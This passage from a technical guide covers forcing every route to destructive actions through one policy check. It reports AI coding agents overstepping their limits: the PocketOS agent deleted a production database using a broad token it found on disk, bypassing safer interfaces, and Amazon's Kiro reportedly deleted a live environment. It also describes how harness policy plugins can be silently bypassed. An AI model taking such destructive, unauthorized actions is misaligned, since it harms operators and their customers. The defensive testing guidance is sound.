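An endpoint is an address or command through which programs use a service. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* listed deletion among the ordinary operations, with a warning that it was permanent, although Abdelwahab calls the endpoint the agent used a "legacy endpoint", which suggests it had been forgotten.

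On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to fix a storage conflict had already used the same command on the wrong volume and lost production data. In the customer's forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee explained that the 48-hour wait applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The post doesn't mention an agent, so the missing delay was a risk for human users too.

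Railway changed the endpoint within days. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the API now remain recoverable for 48 hours, and Abdelwahab adds that backup deletion is also delayed. The token would still allow the request, but the deletion would not become final for two days, and PocketOS could reverse it in that time.

Some gaps may remain. Customers can also wipe a volume, which empties it without deleting it. A reply in the thread *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, May 2026) indicates that wiping doesn't get the 48-hour wait. If so, wiping a volume still destroys its data without allowing time to reverse the decision. In another thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous), a customer reattached a deleted volume and still couldn't get the data back. The data came from a development system,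 so little was at stake, but the failure is a good reason to practise a recovery before relying on it.

Abdelwahab recommends Railway's new connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and claims that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The PocketOS case contradicts that claim, because safer interfaces already existed and the agent bypassed them with a token it had found on disk.

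### An old interface at Microsoft

Microsoft's business customers manage accounts and logins through Entra ID, where each customer has a separate area called a tenant. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw (CVE-2025-55241) that could have given him control of almost any tenant.

Microsoft's internal services used "Actor tokens" to act as a particular user when contacting one another. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, explains that the Azure AD Graph API, an older management interface, failed to check that an Actor token came from the tenant being accessed. Someone with a token from one company's tenant could therefore access another company's, even as an administrator.

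Issuing a token also left no record, nobody could revoke one during its 24-hour life, and customers' own access restrictions didn't apply. Changes to a tenant usually left an audit entry, but the old interface didn't log requests that only read data, although its successor does. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records, but customers had little way to confirm that themselves.

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft released a fix worldwide three days later. On 6 August it also restricted Actor tokens for the old interface essentially to its own internal services. SecurityWeek reported that customers didn't need to do anything. But Expert Insights said many services still depended on the old interface, and advised companies to find those connections and move them to the newer one.

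The shop would have a small version of this problem if it opened a second online store and used the same refund service for both. The service would have to check that a key belongs to the same store as the order. Otherwise, anyone with a valid key for one store could refund the other's customers.

### The outage at Amazon

The third case is less clear, because Amazon and some of its employees disagree about what happened. In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Financial Times reported that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and The Decoder reported that the resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon coding tool.

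Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon said the outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one region, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the claim of a second event that affected AWS "entirely false", but it also told reporters that the second incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, so a second incident may have happened without customers noticing.

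Amazon's explanation contradicts the newspaper's less than its tone suggests. An overly broad role made the deletion possible, and an agent reportedly chose to do it. The fix is the same under either explanation. Amazon says it now requires peer review for production access, though The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents' access.

### Moving the check behind the dashboard

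The shop should first move every confirmation from the web page to the refund service, which looks up the supervisor's approval whichever route a request takes. The dashboard can still warn the employee that a $140 refund needs a supervisor's approval, but nothing should depend on that warning.

The confirmation must also be one that an agent can't give itself. Crane wants companies to require this, but an agent could pass one of the checks he suggests, typing the volume's name. Railway's command-line program has a similar weakness. The code in Docs.rs' *railwayapp 5.6.1* includes a confirmation prompt, but one of its examples deletes a volume with the option `--yes`, which presumably answers the prompt in advance. A supervisor should confirm on her own device, under a login that the agent can't use.

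A delay helps with actions that people often regret. Since the shop can't recall a refund, the delay has to come before the request goes to the payment provider. For example, the service could hold any dashboard refund above $1,000 for an hour and notify the finance manager. For a deletion, the service can remove the data from use immediately and erase it two days later. Whoever requests the deletion shouldn't be able to end the wait early, or an agent with the same token could skip the delay by sending a second request.

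### Tokens with one job

A token should give a program access to only the operations and data it needs, for only as long as it needs them. PocketOS's domain token exceeded all three limits because it permitted deletion, covered the whole account and was long-lived.

The shop's dashboard needs only permission to request refunds from the refund service. Its token could expire after an eight-hour shift. The maintenance script needs no standing token. An engineer who has to repair failed refunds can request a one-hour token for the orders on her list.

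If a supplier doesn't offer narrow tokens, the shop can keep the broad token in a gateway, as it does with its payment keys. PocketOS could have used a gateway that allowed domain changes and refused everything else. Naming a broad token "domains only" doesn't stop it from being used to delete a database.

Expiry limits how long a forgotten copy of a token works, but it might not have protected PocketOS, because an agent that finds a token with broad permissions during the one hour it is valid needs only seconds to use it.

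### Retiring an old endpoint

Railway marks retired parts of its API as deprecated and keeps them working for a transition period before removing them. Customers need that time to update their programs, but the old endpoints can still have the same effects they always had. The deprecation mark is only a notice to developers, and an agent may never read it.

For an old refund endpoint, the shop could proceed as follows:

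1. Make the endpoint pass every request to the refund service on the first day, so that old programs get the current rules while they wait for replacement.
2. Log each request with its caller for at least a month, or longer if some programs run only at the end of a quarter.
3. Move the known callers to the new endpoint and announce a closing date.
4. Switch the old endpoint off for an hour during office hours, and see which programs fail.
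5. Close it for good, revoke the keys that only it accepted and delete the code.

Knight Capital stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A company may also keep an old interface open for years because it can't tell who still depends on it and closing it seems risky.

### Credentials out of an agent's reach

An agent working on a developer's computer can usually read whatever the developer can, including old configuration files. Crane later told PC Gamer that the company had made a mistake by keeping a production key on its computer.

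The shop should run its coding agent under a separate account, in a container or virtual machine that holds only the project's files. Administrative keys belong in a password vault that opens only after a person logs in and leaves no copies on disk. The agent shouldn't run in a window where an engineer is logged in as an administrator, because its commands would use her rights. If the agent sometimes needs an administrative action, it can request one through a gateway that holds the key.

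### An emergency route for refunds

Suppose the server that holds the refund rules and approvals crashes at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The refund service fails closed, and most customers can wait until Monday. But a billing error that afternoon charged seven customers an extra $140 each, and some of them may face bank fees over the weekend.

If the shop has no plan for when its main check fails, someone will probably look for a payment key and send the refunds by hand. That key will still be on someone's laptop afterwards. A planned emergency route avoids this by using a smaller check that still works.

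Two employees write an emergency order, and each signs it with a hardware key. The refund service already has a list of the five people who may sign and the information it needs to verify their signatures, so it doesn't have to contact the failed server or the company's login system.

| Part of the order | Friday's order | What the refund service enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | The payments engineer and the support manager | Two different people from the list, and no agents or programs |
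| Scope | Refunds to the original cards on seven listed orders | No other orders, cards or actions |
| Amount | $140 each, $980 in total | No more than the $1,000 emergency allowance |
| Duration | 45 minutes | No refunds after that |
| Number | E-17 | The order works once |

The allowance keeps the shop within its $5,000 daily cap. The shop reserves $1,000 of the cap for emergencies, which leaves at most $4,000 for its other routes. The service can then pay the seven refunds without knowing the day's total, which may be on the failed server. It records each refund itself, with the usual permanent number and idempotency key, and copies the records across once the server is running again.

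As soon as the service accepts the order, before it pays anyone, it alerts the finance manager by text message and automated phone call. She can cancel any refunds that haven't gone out. The shop should decide in advance what happens if neither alert gets through. Refunds totaling $980 to known customers could reasonably proceed, but an emergency database deletion should wait.

On the next working day, someone who didn't sign the order compares the refunds with the customers' payments and runs the normal policy check on each refund. The reviewer should also ask why the emergency route was needed. If staff use it every week, the ordinary route needs fixing.

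This route doesn't help if the refund service itself is down. For that case, the shop should keep a standby copy of the service rather than a spare payment key, which would be another way to bypass the policy checks.

### The cost during an outage

Engineers may object that these controls slow them down in an emergency. If the site goes down at three in the morning, the second signer may be asleep, and a small company may have only one engineer. A narrow token may lack a permission the fix requires. Delays can also hurt customers, such as someone who needs a refund today to pay for a refrigerator repair.

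Most repairs don't need these controls. Restarting a program, returning to an earlier version or blocking traffic is usually reversible, and one engineer should be able to do it immediately. Stopping refunds should likewise never require two people. Abdelwahab proposes the same division, with a slow process for destructive actions and a fast one for recoverable actions.

A delayed deletion needn't hold up the repair either. The engineer can detach a damaged database and start a new one within minutes, while the old data remain available for two days. If a database is exposing private records, she can cut off access to it first and erase it later.

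Hasty repairs can also cause outages. Both the PocketOS agent and, reportedly, Amazon's agent deleted something to fix a smaller problem. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and the recovery took days, so even a half-hour wait for a second person would have been short by comparison.

The objection still partly holds for irreversible actions that can't wait, and neither Railway nor Amazon has said how much time its new controls add. A company should therefore time its emergency route in a drill. If two signatures take 40 minutes to collect at night, it needs more people who can sign, or two people on call at a time. A company with one engineer could ask its accountant or an outside support firm to be the second signer. If it can't find anyone, it could use an alert and a delay, which are weaker than a second signer but much better than a permanent administrator key.

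## Testing that every route reaches the check

The shop has moved its refund rules into one service and planned an emergency route, so all seven refund routes should reach the policy check. *Governed MCP* had to withdraw a similar claim after a new test, so the shop should test its own. It can search the code for unchecked paths, try forbidden refunds on every route, remove the gate's permission to pay, and compare the refunds with the gate's decisions.

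### Searching the code for unchecked paths

A program-analysis tool follows the possible paths through the code from each entry point to an effect, without running the code, and reports any path that doesn't include the check. Khan's proof for SoundGate concerned the decisions inside a gate, whereas this kind of analysis checks whether the surrounding code reaches the gate.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, applied the method to the Linux kernel checks that security modules such as SELinux rely on. They labelled each protected object, such as a file, "unchecked" until it had passed a security check, and allowed sensitive functions to accept only "checked" objects. A tool called CQUAL then reported every place where an unchecked object could reach one of those functions, much as a compiler reports an error when a program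 supplies text in place of a number.

CQUAL found 524 suspect paths in four parts of the kernel, 431 of them in the networking code. Most were false alarms, according to the paper's section *Type Error Rates*. Many came from harmless functions that only prepared an object or counted its users. After the researchers identified these functions by hand and excluded them, 126 paths remained.

The researchers showed that one of the flaws was exploitable. The kernel checked a file, then looked it up again before locking it, and the second lookup could return a different file. A patch fixed the flaw. Ordinary testing would probably have missed it, because normal programs don't swap files between the two lookups. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes tools the same researchers built to check the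 kernel as it runs. Such tools can check only the code that the test programs run.

CQUAL requires the sensitive operations to be identified in advance. *Kratos* (Shao, Ott and colleagues, 2016) avoids this requirement by comparing routes with each other. It maps which functions can call which in Android's system services and records the security checks along the way. If two routes lead to the same internal function but only one includes a particular check, Kratos reports them.

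For example, Kratos found three ways to end a phone call. One service required a permission reserved for the system, and another required a permission that ordinary apps could get. The third, a receiver for broadcast messages, performed no checks. The shop's callback program would have the same gap if it paid refunds without a policy check.

Shao and colleagues reviewed the tool's reports for six versions of Android by hand and found that 18% to 31% of those for each version were false alarms. An outside app could exploit fewer than a fifth of the genuine inconsistencies. The others often required a permission reserved for the system. The tool helped uncover 14 vulnerabilities, 11 of them in hidden interfaces that app developers weren't supposed to use. Nobody knows how many inconsistencies it missed because no complete list exists. Comparing routes also can't reveal a missing check if every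 route lacks it.

*PeX*, by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2019), describes a tool that analyzes a Linux kernel of 15.8 million lines. The tool starts with a short list of known checks and works out which functions they usually protect. It then follows the paths from system calls to those functions and reports any path where the usual check is missing, differs from the check on other paths, or runs twice.

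PeX produced 2,088 groups of warnings. The researchers, who weren't kernel developers themselves, reported 36 errors to the kernel developers. The developers confirmed 14, of which 12 were missing or inconsistent checks and two were unnecessary repeats of a check. One of the 12 let a program affect the kernel's random-number generator without the administrator permission that other routes required. The developers made no change for the other 22, in nine cases because they believed that nobody could exploit the error.

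Less than 1% of the groups therefore led to a confirmed error. The researchers suspected that some of the unreported warnings were also real, and they didn't prove the rest false. One engineer would still struggle to review 2,088 groups.

The kernel and agent code are both hard to analyse because the targets of some calls are chosen as the program runs. The kernel contains about 115,000 such calls. PeX could not resolve about 8% of them, so its results could be missing paths through those calls. In an agent framework, the model's text determines which tool runs, and Khan's scanner for agent code also misses calls of this kind.

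The shop can make the analysis much easier by changing the code first. If a single function in the refund service sends requests to the provider and runs the policy check itself, the shop only has to confirm that no other code contacts the provider. A simple search can look for such code each time the shop builds its software. The search won't detect a script on an engineer's laptop or an employee logging in to the provider's website, and it can't show whether $100 is the right approval limit.

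### Sending a forbidden refund down every route

A refusal test submits the same forbidden refund by every route in the inventory and passes only if each attempt gets the same refusal. The tester should send the live tool call directly to the harness rather than through the model, because a cautious model might decline to propose the refund, and the call would then never reach the gate.

The shop's first run might look like this:

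| Route | How the tester starts it | $140 without approval | Approved $140, with $4,950 already paid that day | Approved $140, after the principal lost refund rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected on every route* | | *Refused: no approval* | *Refused: daily cap* | *Refused: no permission* |
| Live tool call | Submits the call to the harness | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Resume after approval | Resumes a stored refund | Refused | Refused | Refused |
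| Retry worker | Puts a job in the retry queue | Refused | Refused | **Paid** |
| Nightly batch | Adds a returned item and starts the batch | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Payment provider's callback | Sends a signed test message for a cancelled order | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Staff dashboard | Sends the request without opening the page | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Maintenance script | Runs it on a list with one order | **Paid** | **Paid** | **Paid** |

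The pattern of failures helps locate the fault. The maintenance script paid in all three tests, so it probably still has its own payment key and never contacts the refund service. The shop should revoke that key. The retry worker failed only when the principal had lost permission, which suggests that its jobs reach the service but rely on an old decision. If every route had paid in the same test, the likely cause would be a faulty rule.

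The tester should count a refund as refused only if the gate recorded a refusal for the expected reason and the provider has no record of the refund. Without the gate's record, a crashed worker or an expired test key could look like a successful refusal. The tester should also send a permitted $20 refund through each route to confirm that the route works.

A separate test system is the safest place to run most of these tests, but it may have different keys from the live system and may lack the maintenance script. The shop can repeat a small part of the test on the live system. It could buy something from itself for $1 with a company card and add a rule that forbids any refund on that order. If the gate fails to block a refund, the shop only refunds itself $1.

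The test covers only the routes and rules in the table, so it won't try a forbidden refund on a route that nobody has listed.

### Taking away the gate's permission

For this test, the shop disables the refund service's key at the provider and then starts a permitted refund on each of the seven routes. None of the refunds should go through. If money still leaves the account, some program or person has another working credential.

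Unlike the refusal test, this one can reveal a route that isn't on the list, because ordinary work continues. The shop sees such a route only if a person or program uses it before the key works again. A one-hour test at midday would miss an unlisted job that runs at 2 a.m. or at the end of a quarter. Refunds held up by the test can wait in the queue and go through a fresh policy check afterwards. If the shop replaces its keys regularly, it can run the test by leaving a gap between revoking the old key and installing the new one.

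This test can pass even when a route skips the policy check. For example, the refund service might have an old internal function that pays without running the check. Because that function uses the service's key, it stops working when the key does and appears to be covered. A code search or a refusal test on that function would reveal the fault.

The shop should run a related test with the key in place but with the server that holds the rules switched off. Every ordinary route should refuse to pay. If a payment goes through, that route fails open. The shop should run this test on a separate system, because a failure on the live one would send real money without a check. The emergency route is meant to work without that server, so it needs its own test, with and without valid signatures.

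### Matching every refund to a decision

Log comparison checks the record of effects against the record of policy decisions to find effects that no decision allowed. Suppose the shop does this for the refund service's first year. The provider's record contains 12,400 refunds, and the gate's log has a matching decision for 12,371 of them. The other 29 refunds (0.23%) have no matching decision.

A manager might accept 0.23% as a small error rate, but sorting the refunds by route gives a different impression:

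| Route | Refunds | With a matching decision | Without | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live tool call | 6,210 | 6,210 | 0 | 0% |
| Resume after approval | 1,140 | 1,137 | 3 | 0.26% |
| Retry worker | 380 | 374 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Nightly batch | 3,450 | 3,450 | 0 | 0% |
| Payment provider's callback | 610 | 610 | 0 | 0% |
| Staff dashboard | 590 | 590 | 0 | 0% |
| Maintenance script | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
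| Total | 12,400 | 12,371 | 29 | 0.23% |

The three routes need different repairs. The maintenance script bypassed the check every time. The retry worker's six refunds might be second payments on decisions that each allowed only one. The three resumed refunds might have gone out with a different amount from the one the supervisor approved.

The comparison finds these cases only if it is strict. Each effect should match an earlier decision with the same permanent refund number, amount, card and principal, and each decision should match at most one refund. If the shop compared only order numbers, the duplicates and the changed amounts would appear to match.

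Some mismatches will come from faults in the records, such as a clock that runs fast or a log entry that arrived late. The shop should still investigate every mismatch, because it can't tell a missing record from a missing check without looking. It should also search in the other direction, for approved refunds that never reached the provider, because those customers may still be waiting.

### When a route also skips the log

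The provider's record is essential. If the shop used its own list of refunds instead, and the maintenance script never wrote to that list, the list would contain 12,380 refunds, nine of them without a decision. The measured error rate would fall to 0.07%, and the script, which is the worst route, would be missing from the results.

The record of effects should therefore come from the system where effects happen, and the programs under test shouldn't be able to change that record. For refunds, the bank statement is a second source.

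Some effects have no outside record, such as when an agent deletes customer records from the shop's own database. The shop can compare totals instead. Say it had 50,000 records yesterday, and the gate has since allowed 120 additions and 80 deletions. If all of those changes went through, there should now be 50,040 records. A count of 50,037 would then mean that at least three records were deleted without a decision from the gate. This is a weaker test, because an unrecorded addition can hide an unrecorded deletion, and changes to existing records don't affect the total.

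Running the comparison every night instead of once a year would have revealed the script after its first refund instead of its twentieth.

### Why a random sample misses rare routes

Auditors often check a random sample of transactions, which works well for estimating how often a common error occurs but poorly for finding a rare route. If one route carries 1 in 10,000 actions, a random sample of 1,000 actions has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of missing it. The auditor would need to sample roughly 30,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing the route at least once.

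The maintenance script is less rare and accounts for 20 of the year's 12,400 refunds, but a random sample of 100 refunds would still miss it about 85% of the time.

A computer can match all 12,400 refunds, so the shop doesn't need to sample them for matching. If a person needs to read some refunds in full, the shop should choose some from every route, such as 20 from each. That sample would include every refund the script made.

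### A gate that worked until someone changed a setting

A test result describes the system as it was when the test ran. In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people later restart an agent harness, change its settings or save an approval. They examined five released harnesses (DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Claude Code, Pi and Deep Agents) and the code of 14 plugins by independent developers.

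The main case combined two plugins in DeepSeek Harness. One sent each proposed action to a policy service, and the other asked a person for approval. By default, the harness called the plugins in the order they registered and stopped when one answered. The approval plugin always answered for file edits, so if it registered first, the policy service never received the edit.

Xia and colleagues put the policy plugin first and confirmed that it checked an edit. They then used the documented switch from "observe" mode, which is for calibrating the policy, to "enforce" mode. The switch removed the policy plugin and registered it again at the end of the line. Enforcement was now officially on, but the policy no longer received any edits:

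| Latest operation | Test edits that the policy checked |
|---|---|
| Policy plugin placed first, in observe mode | 1 of 1 |
| Switch to enforce mode | 0 of 5 |
| Approval plugin turned off and on again | 5 of 5 |
| Next mode switch | 0 of 5 |

The counts are for each run of the harness, and repeated runs gave the same results. After the first switch, an edit that the policy prohibited went ahead once the operator approved it. The runs that checked all five edits and those that checked none had identical plugins and final settings, and differed only in their history of operations.

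None of the health checks the researchers recorded revealed the problem. Both plugins were active, and the policy still blocked a forbidden file read. The researchers found the loss by comparing each edit with the policy service's records, as in the shop's log comparison.

The agent's work also didn't reveal the skipped policy checks. In one task, a model added a feature to a program under two harness setups, and its work passed all 390 existing tests in both. After the switch, all 44 of the model's relevant actions had a policy decision in the setup that kept the policy in use, compared with none of 19 in the other.

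In OpenCode, a policy plugin reviewed only actions that still needed a person's approval, as documented. When the operator answered "always" to one edit, OpenCode saved the approval and stopped asking about edits, so the plugin stopped reviewing them. The next prohibited edit went through unchecked in all four runs. Withdrawing the saved approval restored the check. In Claude Code, a plugin still checked both test commands after someone had saved an approval, and it blocked the destructive one.

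Even a change to logging could weaken a rule. Airlock, a plugin for DeepSeek Harness, tracks which text in a conversation came from untrusted sources. Changing only where it wrote its logs made the harness restart it, and the new copy had no record of the earlier untrusted source. An edit that should have been blocked because of the untrusted text then went ahead.

Several repairs worked in the tested cases. Moving the approval question to after the plugins kept all five edits under policy review, and so did locking the policy plugin into first position. Other repairs solved only part of the problem. One kept the correct order through a mode switch but lost it on a fresh start, and another did the reverse. A developer who tested only the operation that caused the original failure could have approved either one.

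Xia and colleagues chose their cases to expose different weaknesses, so the study shows that these failures happen in released software, but it doesn't show how common they are. The affected versions of DeepSeek Harness were developer previews. Most tests used scripted models and operators, although live models reproduced the main failures.

The order of plugins doesn't affect the shop's two limits, which the refund service enforces outside the harness. Plugin order could remove the hook's checks on the conversation, but the service would then refuse the agent's refunds because they lacked a signed decision, and somebody would notice.

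### Checks before a release

Before releasing a new version of any program that can cause a refund, the shop should confirm that:

1. The inventory lists every active key at the provider, every holder of each key and every route.
2. Only one function in the code contacts the provider, and it runs the policy check before sending anything.
3. Every forbidden refund in the matrix gets the expected refusal, with a matching entry in the gate's log and no refund at the provider.
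4. A permitted refund succeeds on every route.
5. No route pays while the refund service's key is disabled, and no ordinary route pays while the rules server is off.
6. The forbidden refunds still fail after a fresh start, after a settings change, and after both in the order in which the staff normally do them.
7. Someone has explained every refund without a decision in the latest log comparison.

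If a payment goes through in any test that expects a refusal, the shop should block the release, even if people rarely use that route. The shop can automate most of the list. Disabling the live key is more disruptive, so the shop could do that every three months and use the test system for ordinary releases.

### Events that should trigger a new test

Many of the changes that can open a side door involve no new release. The shop should repeat the relevant tests after any of these events:

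| Event | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Someone creates a payment key or widens its rights | A new route may exist | Inventory, then the test with the service's key disabled |
| Someone adds a queue, schedule, callback or staff tool | A new route may exist | Inventory and the refusal matrix |
| Someone installs, updates, restarts or reconfigures a plugin, even if only its logging changes | The order of checks, or what a plugin remembers | Forbidden refunds on the agent's routes |
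| Someone switches a policy from observing to enforcing | The policy may no longer receive every action | Forbidden refunds on the agent's routes |
| Someone saves an "always allow" answer | Later actions may skip review | The same action, in a form that the policy forbids |
| The shop updates its agent framework or harness | Pauses, retries and plugin order | The full refusal matrix, including a restart |
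| The shop changes a refund rule or a role's permissions | Old jobs may carry old decisions | Queued and retried refunds |
| The shop restores a database or moves to a standby system | Old approvals, keys or settings may have returned | Inventory and the full refusal matrix |
| Staff use the emergency route | Temporary access may still be active | Inventory, then the emergency route with a used order |

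The shop won't hear about every such event, because a supplier may update its software overnight or an employee may click "always" without telling anyone. The shop should therefore compare the logs every night and attempt the forbidden $1 refund through each live route once a day.
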